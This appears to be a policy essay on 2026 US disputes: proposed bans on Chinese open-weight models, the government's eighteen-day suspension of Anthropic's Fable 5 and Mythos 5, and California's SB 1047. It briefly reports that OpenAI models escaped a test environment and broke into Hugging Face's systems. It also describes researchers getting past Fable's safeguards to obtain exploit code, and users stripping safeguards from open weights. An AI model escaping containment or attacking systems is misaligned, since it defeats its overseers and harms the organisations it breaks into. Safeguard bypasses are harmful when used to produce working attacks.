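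The price of the new model matters more. A hypothetical startup has $3 million in annual revenue and $3 million in the bank. It spends $500,000 a year on a Chinese model and $2.8 million on everything else, so it loses $300,000 a year and has enough money for ten years. If an American open-weight model costs 25 percent more, the startup loses $425,000 a year and its money lasts seven years. If it has to use a closed model at five times the price, it loses $2.3 million a year and runs out of money in about 16 months.

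An American company barred from using a Chinese model could also raise its prices. Its American competitors would face the same ban, so customers might have to accept the increase. A foreign competitor could keep using the Chinese model and charge less, unless the ban also covered imported software.

DoorDash's estimates therefore neither support nor refute the claim that a ban would kill hundreds of startups, because DoorDash has many engineers and could keep delivering food without Chinese models. The companies most at risk are those that sell AI itself at a low price, have trained a Chinese model extensively on their own data, and have little money left. A ban would probably close few of them if they had a year's notice and a good American open-weight substitute, but an immediate ban that left only expensive closed models could close many more.

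## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered blocking American companies' access to Chinese open-weight models, including companies that do no work for the government. Startups, chip makers and cloud providers objected within days. By mid-November officials were discussing a much weaker rule that would only require companies to disclose which Chinese models they use.

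### Plans that officials dropped in 2025

Officials had tried before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes four plans from 2025:

- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese AI developers on its *Entity List*, a list of foreign parties with which certain dealings need a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish a warning about Chinese developers.
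- The president would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce would use its powers over supply chains to write rules against Chinese open models.

Other officials blocked all four because they feared that regulation would stifle innovation. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and colleagues who worried more about security had gained influence. On 8 July, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the government wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese AI. The model that set off the public dispute came out a week later.

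### Kimi K3 and the charge of copying

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third among all models, though Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. K3 also cost far less than American models of similar quality.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He also said that Moonshot had accessed export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations could follow (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

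Moonshot denied the charge. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected it and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. There is fairly specific evidence that Moonshot had copied from American models at some point. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

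It is much less clear that copying Fable explains how good K3 is. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and had itself complained about distillation.

According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists others that officials floated, such as declaring a national emergency,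 having financial regulators send companies warning letters, and calling companies before hostile congressional committees.

### What the law allows

Most of these powers restrict dealings with a foreign company, but a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own servers may have no dealings with the developer. The powers therefore fit hosted models much better than published weights.

An American company needs a licence to export certain goods, software or technology to anyone on the Entity List, but Stout points out that a listing does not stop an American from downloading a public model. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list, and in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face still ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

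A listing could affect users of a hosted model more. A programmer who sends a company's private code to Moonshot's servers is sending technology to a foreign party, which might require a licence if Moonshot were listed. This may be why one of Axios' sources said listing the Chinese developers would effectively cut off American access.

The export rules have also favoured published weights. They generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. When the government first restricted exports of model weights, in January 2025, it exempted publicly available models, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes.

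A second route is the Commerce Department's programme on foreign technology in supply chains, known as ICTS. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways to use it: banning one company's products or banning a category of technology. In 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Either approach could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services.

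Restricting large hosts would be the most practical option, because they are few and easy to find. But the Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a version hosted in Europe. Anysphere, for example, trained Cursor's Composer 2 from a Kimi model. If the rule covered everything derived from a Chinese model, Anysphere would have to start again from a different one, but if it exempted models that had been trained further, other companies could avoid it by doing a little further training.

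Sanctions on a developer would forbid Americans to pay it or sign contracts with it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had done neither, so sanctions would at first change little for them. But Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sanctions would prevent these companies from signing, but would not affect smaller hosts that need no agreement. Sanctions could therefore remove K3 from the biggest American clouds and leave it on the small ones.

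The supply-chain programme and most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law at issue in the 2026 tariff case. The argument that won that case would not help against a ban, but the act forbids the president to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", such as publications and films. Courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and Stout expects it to hinder a ban on a free model file.

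It is unsettled how far the exemption covers model weights. They resemble a publication because they are free files that anyone may copy, but they also perform tasks, as a machine does. The exemption also does not bind Congress, which in 2024 passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

Users could also claim that a ban violates freedom of speech. The CEPA think tank expects export controls on models to revive old disputes over the First Amendment's protection of source code, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog traces the exemptions for published software and informational materials to the same constitutional values. The argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers read code and use it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody can read billions of numbers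 that way. A researcher who wants to study or republish the weights would probably have a better claim than a company that wants cheap customer service.

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes sending complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. That would at least require Anthropic to prove its case. But a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet, so an order against a download would probably fail.

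| | Using Moonshot's own service | Hosting K3 for customers | Running a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | May need a licence to send private code or technology | Little direct effect | No direct effect |
| Supply-chain rule | Bannable | Bannable | Bannable on paper, but hard to detect |
| Sanctions | No payments to Moonshot | Blocked for large hosts, which need an agreement | Legally uncertain |

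### The startups' letter

On 22 July, the day Kratsios made his accusation, nearly 200 companies wrote to President Trump, Lutnick, Kratsios and other officials. The letter went through the Little Tech Association, a new group running its first campaign on the issue. The signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton.

The startups asked for strong American open-weight models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models ..." (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*). They wanted targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions. Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they also warned a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

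The first warning is probably exaggerated, at least for a ban with a long transition period, because most startups could switch models. Supporters of restrictions also used an inflated number. A week later, Senator Cotton told Lutnick that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models.

Olson's theory does not predict that 200 small firms will organise. But signing a letter takes almost no effort, so C is close to zero and even a company with a small stake meets the condition F × V > C. The letter is good evidence that many startups disliked the idea of a ban, but not of how much they would have spent to stop one.

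### The open-weights letter

The second letter came from much larger companies. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. They asked the government to

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets and testing tools
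- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules, without restricting distillation in general.

The signatories conceded that developers cannot recall weights once they publish them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face had just needed such a model in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. Safeguards on closed American models blocked its request to analyse the attack because the request contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, which helped it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, as Uren describes. This supports access, though American developers could also meet the need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model.

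Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observed that none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash soon joined, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. Airbnb was not on the list either, although its chief executive had publicly praised Qwen.

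Most signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Forlini (2026) explains several of these reasons in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

| Signatories | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell | Sales of chips and servers to companies that run models themselves |
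| Microsoft, Google | Revenue from offering open models to their customers |
| Replit, DoorDash | Cheaper models, and pressure on closed developers to cut prices |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the startups they invest in |
| Meta, Reflection, Arcee AI | Freedom to publish their own weights |
| OpenAI | Less government control over which models companies may offer |

Nvidia's position is the easiest to explain with Olson's theory. OpenAI and Anthropic buy many of its chips but are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Companies that run open models could replace them as customers. Nvidia had a large enough stake to justify campaigning alone, and the startups benefited without contributing.

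The letter never mentions China, which made it easier for companies with conflicting interests to sign. Reflection and Arcee AI publish American open-weight models, so a ban on Chinese ones would remove some of their strongest competitors, but they could still defend open weights in general. The 270 names therefore overstate the opposition to a ban on Chinese models. Some signatories did object to a ban directly. Huang told Axios that American firms should be allowed to use Chinese models, and Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent".

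### OpenAI, Anthropic and the charge of self-interest

The startups also warned that a ban would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, went further, saying that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. His claim needs different evidence, because a ban could benefit a company that never asked for one.

A ban would probably help OpenAI and Anthropic, but by less than the startups suggested. Customers who replaced Kimi with a closed model from either company would pay several times what they paid before, but those who switched to Nvidia's Nemotron would pay neither company anything. The closed developers would gain more if there were fewer good American open-weight models.

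Both companies publicly opposed a ban. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI did not explain how the framework would work. Ball at first argued that the government should create regulatory uncertainty around Chinese models, but retracted this after criticism, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026). Stout reads Ball as predicting such a policy.

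In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He said that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or a foreign army, and would protect American AI companies from competition. He instead supported tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that a model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years.

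Critics see Anthropic's distillation policy as an indirect way to ban Chinese models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that the policy would let the government exclude these models based on unproven accusations, while leaving other open models alone. Anthropic does not propose this in its statement, and it calls a blanket ban the wrong remedy for distillation. But it doesn't say which penalties it would accept, and some, such as sanctions, could make a model unavailable to American users.

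There is less evidence of private lobbying. Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI reported $1 million, up from $560,000, according to AI Directory. The topics included national security and export controls. This spending came before Kimi K3, and the totals don't show what either company requested on Chinese models.

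The more direct claims come from unnamed people. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic privately pushed for restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic's denial and the Times report could both be true, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation are also restrictions on Chinese rivals. Both companies probably lobbied for measures that would hurt Chinese developers, but the public record does not establish that either asked for a ban on American use of Chinese models.

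### The case for restrictions

The officials and lawmakers who favoured restrictions had concerns independent of what OpenAI or Anthropic wanted, including insecure code, hidden behaviour and long-term dependence. John Moolenaar of the House China committee stressed that some risks remain even when a company runs the model on its own machines. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, adds that it is hard to confine a ban to sensitive uses, because code that a startup writes may later end up with a defence contractor.

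Even so, the former official thinks a rushed ban would fail. Users would keep the weights they had already downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The official thinks the government should first test Chinese models and publish the results, then use them to decide which models to restrict and for which purposes. It has been slow to do this. Government testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months. The official estimates that regular testing would cost about $60 million a year.

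*Regulate, Don't Ban* also favours testing but opposes singling out Chinese developers. Under its proposal, any capable model could enter the American market if it passed. China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to get approval before offering a model to its public. The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on the choice of tests, even though the rule looks neutral. The former State Department official wants to test for alignment with a foreign government's ideology and expects that no current Chinese model would pass. A test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would be easier to defend to users because it would measure the danger rather than the developer's nationality.

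Some US senators also blamed the administration for the demand. They wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open weights. In June, the government had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. A company that has just lost access to an American model may find open weights appealing because nobody can switch off a model it has downloaded.

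### From a ban to a disclosure duty

After the outcry in July, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times. However, Sharma (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* in September that officials were reportedly still weighing Entity List designations.

On 18 November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Until then, officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over the dispute.

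A disclosure duty burdens a company very little unless its customers care, in which case the company could lose sales or feel pressed to switch models. Airbnb's response suggests that it expected some customers to care. It said that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones, through American providers.

Disclosure is also harder to campaign against than a ban. Companies would have to argue publicly against telling customers which models they use, and Nvidia has less reason to fight a notice on a website than a law that removes its customers' models. Disclosure would also help show how many companies run Chinese weights on their own servers, which nobody currently knows. But a notice reading only "Chinese model" doesn't distinguish a model that summarizes refund calls from an agent that rewrites a hospital's software. *Test, Standardize,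 Restrict* calls such labels meaningless without public test results. That is too strong, but customers would learn more from a label that described what the model does and how it performed.

Two days after the Reuters report, the chairmen of the two House committees released the findings of the investigation they had begun in April. Despite its harsh title, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) recommends restricting Chinese models only in government work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer guests, and DoorDash could keep using Kimi to check routine code.

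These recommendations would give the best-known commercial users little reason to object. Hospitals, banks and power companies could still become opponents, depending on which functions count as high-risk. The committees had also examined whether American policy leaves companies choosing between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. A good American open-weight model would make restrictions easier to pass, because users would lose less.

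### Why no ban followed

The timing suggests that industry resistance influenced the administration. Officials were considering severe measures in July, industry protested, and the administration changed course. The New York Times, citing more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, described the reversal as a response to the protests. In November, Reuters' sources still gave industry's likely anger as a reason for caution.

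But a general dislike of regulation had been enough to make officials reject similar plans in 2025, before the startups organised. By 20 July, before either letter, Politico had also reported, according to Shopifreaks, that the Commerce Department would not act soon. The campaign may have strengthened an existing reluctance, much as the steel users' campaign made it easier for President Bush to retreat.

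The administration may also have held off on a ban to protect relations with Beijing. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. The visit could explain the delay over the summer, but not the lack of a ban two months later. Reuters' sources suggest the administration also wanted to protect the relationship afterwards.

Difficulty of enforcement is only a partial explanation. It is a good reason not to try to stop the use of private copies, but the government could have barred large cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and enforced that ban fairly well. It had also banned DeepSeek from many of its own systems, although products built on DeepSeek's models are hard to trace. Enforcement problems affected which restrictions made sense, and probably made disclosure and limits on federal contractors more attractive.

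User resistance was therefore probably one of several obstacles that would each have been enough to stop a ban in the summer of 2026. Calling it "user" resistance is slightly misleading, because although the startups that a ban would have hurt wrote first, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta made the phone calls and held the meetings that built the case against it. Nvidia mainly sells to users of open models, so its interests match theirs on access but could diverge on other matters, such as chip exports to China. By November, attention to Nvidia chips smuggled into China had increased the pressure on the administration to be tougher, and startups that had relied on Nvidia's influence could do little about it.

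## The eighteen-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a month before the dispute over Kimi K3, the US government cut off access to two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These are foreign models for everyone outside the United States. Both are hosted, so users had no copy of the weights to run instead.

### How the models went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 is meant for general use and has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

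Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this, and Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern.

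The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

American customers could in principle have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were American. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. If ten million foreigners tried to use the models, a check that caught 99 percent of them would still let 100,000 through, and each could count as a violation. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours, but its older models stayed available. Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users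 in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

On 26 June the department let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Whether access counts as an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter applied to every foreigner in the world, whereas the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

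Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign spies, but that worry hardly explains why the rule also covered Canadians.

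It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which is how the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. But someone who uses Fable receives answers to prompts, not the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it did not yet have that power.

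The department's best argument is probably that access lets foreign laboratories distil a model, and so gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive when the users are foreigners in the United States, but weaker when they are abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

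### What customers and security experts did

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so it would have lost part of its access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential".

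The claim that losing Fable 5 was "existential" for Legion is hard to believe. The model had been available for only three days, which is why the research firm Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited. Legion could still use Anthropic's older models, and its competitors had lost Fable 5 too. The complaint would have been stronger if Anthropic had managed to exclude only foreigners, because rivals with all-American staff would then have kept a tool that Legion's Canadian developers had lost.

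Security experts organised faster. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, started an open letter that had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security chiefs and executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos signed it as individuals. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argued that defenders need the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Its signatories didn't all agree that AI needed regulation, but they wanted any rules to rest on scientific evaluations, go through a democratic process and give developers time to fix problems.

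They also argued that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi, could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had found. This is a good argument against the order, but it weakens their complaint, since defenders could have used those other models in the meantime. They could reply that Fable was better at the work as a whole, even if it had no advantage on the tasks in Amazon's report.

Amazon's researchers had found the flaw, and its cloud business sold the models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm this to a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

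Six days into the suspension, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick for the evidence behind it. In the same letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether rival models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order rescinded.

### What allied governments did

Allied leaders mostly talked about depending less on American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said countries should "build out and diversify", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). A day later, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The European Union had a more immediate complaint. It had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity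 agency only that month, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models. The Grenada Chronicle reported that the European Commission asked that any solution not discriminate against partners. In effect, the allies were asking for an exclusion, as steel users had.

None of the reported responses resembled the list of American exports that the EU had prepared to tax in 2003. Allies wanted more of this product, so taxing it would have hurt their own companies. They could threaten to buy elsewhere, but switching would take years. The German Marshall Fund, which favours European alternatives, thinks full technological independence is unachievable and expects European businesses to keep using American technology for commercial work.

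### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu began releasing its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its shares rose 32.8 percent on the next trading day, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026). The launch of Zhipu's most powerful model could have raised the price even without the order, and because the rise reflects investors' expectations, it does not show how customers responded.

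There is little direct evidence that the suspension caused users to switch models. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) describes an American startup, Lindy, that had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, but its reason was cost. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, among American businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. That period includes the suspension, but also the release of Kimi K3 and months of growth before either.

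A company with a working older Anthropic model had little reason to rebuild its product during an outage of less than three weeks. It had more reason to test a second supplier. Testing costs less than rebuilding and might not appear in these figures.

### Why the government lifted the order

The government's explanation is that Anthropic had dealt with the security problem. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says government testers examined the old and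 new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The order in which access returned supports this explanation. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but it came back first because the government could choose who used it. Fable 5, which had far more customers, came back later. If complaints had driven the decision, Fable 5 would probably have returned first.

But it is unclear how much danger the fix removed. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other experts could check it easily, and the open letter made a similar claim. If the result is right, suspending Fable did little for security, and officials may have welcomed a new safeguard as a respectable reason to back down. President Bush used the steel industry's mergers in much the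 same way in 2003.

The government also got something in return. Anthropic promised to

- give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to offer more. The reversal therefore looks partly like a bargain, and negotiations over safeguards and cooperation best explain its terms. Pressure from users and allies may have shortened the suspension, but officials and the company were already holding daily talks, so the timing alone is not enough to establish this. The government's records would be better evidence.

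| Evidence | If the security problem was resolved | If pressure decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Officials set a standard, and the new safeguards met it before they lifted the order | Officials decided first, or never set a standard |
| Models with the same weakness | Their developers had to make similar fixes | Officials left them alone |
| Internal messages | Officials mainly discuss risk | Officials mainly discuss customers, allies and the lawsuit |

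### The senators' letter and the rules that followed

On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration about the episode (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger and said that the government "cannot be passive" as models gain such abilities, but they objected to how it had acted. They argued that even a justified intervention does harm if nobody can predict the next one, because customers will avoid building American models into important work.

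Kessler had told the House committee that the order needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The senators asked how a company could challenge such an order, and how officials would tell an isolated flaw from an unacceptable risk. They wanted Congress to settle these questions by law.

The rules that followed over the summer were mostly voluntary. An executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, before the suspension, set up a programme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were not only interested in Anthropic. Companies are under some pressure to join the programme, since Kessler said they now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal"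 if they stayed out of it. In August Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, so customers still could not see what would trigger another suspension.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would consider how much a technique gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same thing. A public scale would answer part of the senators' complaint, but companies that sell models have a reason to set a high threshold for action.

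### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The users of a hosted model all lose it at the same moment and for the same reason, and none can stockpile it, so their loss is easy to see and protest. The provider is also a powerful ally. Anthropic could not sell its newest models to anyone, so by Olson's reasoning it had enough at stake to fight the order alone, and its customers benefited from the negotiations without contributing to them.

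The campaign over Chinese open-weight models in July 2026 was larger than the one over Fable, even though no restriction had taken effect and downloaded weights keep running after a ban. A company that ignores such a ban loses nothing at first, and one that obeys it can often negotiate for time to switch. But users of the Chinese models had warning and could organise in advance, while Fable's users learned of the order after they had lost access. A sudden cut-off therefore prevents early lobbying, usually the most useful kind, and provokes a quick protest afterwards.

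The protest in June was strong partly because the order hit Americans too. If providers find a reliable way to check nationality, the government could cut off foreigners without affecting most American customers, who would then have much less reason to object. The trusted-partner list could also have divided users, because it first helped organisations that defend critical infrastructure, and those organisations had the best public case against the order. The government lifted the remaining controls four days later, too soon to tell whether the other users would have lost influence.

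Officials can also lift restrictions on a hosted model more easily. Anthropic could add a safeguard on its own servers and apply it to every copy of Fable at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot update the copies that other people hold, and users can remove its safeguards, as testers did with Zhipu's model. If a government bans such a model because of what criminals can do with it, the developer cannot offer a comparable fix to get the ban lifted.

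## California's two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed two AI safety bills, in 2024 and 2025, that applied to powerful models from any country. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Startups fought the first, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Startups put up much less resistance to the second, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

### What SB 1047 would have required

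The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer of such a model would have had to

- secure the model and write a safety plan before training it
- be able to shut it down
- test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
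- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, which might be far larger.

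The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so a startup running downloaded weights could have kept its copy.

A company that *fine-tuned* someone else's model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, would have taken on a developer's duties under the bill only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A startup that spent $200,000 on fine-tuning would not have had those duties.

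### Why startups feared losing open weights

Startups could still lose the models they built on. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that in June 2024 the investor Y Combinator and a group of AI startups warned that SB 1047 could hold back open-source AI and weaken competition. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out".

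SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not cause critical harm. But anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, as testers later did with Zhipu's model. Critics therefore feared that developers would stop publishing weights to avoid responsibility for copies they could no longer control.

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings its developer $20 million a year in indirect benefits, such as free improvements from outside programmers. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that someone adapts the model and does $20 billion of damage. If a court would make the developer pay for all of it, the expected cost is $40 million a year, twice the benefit, so the developer keeps the weights private. Startups then have to pay for a closed model, even though the bill places no duty on them.

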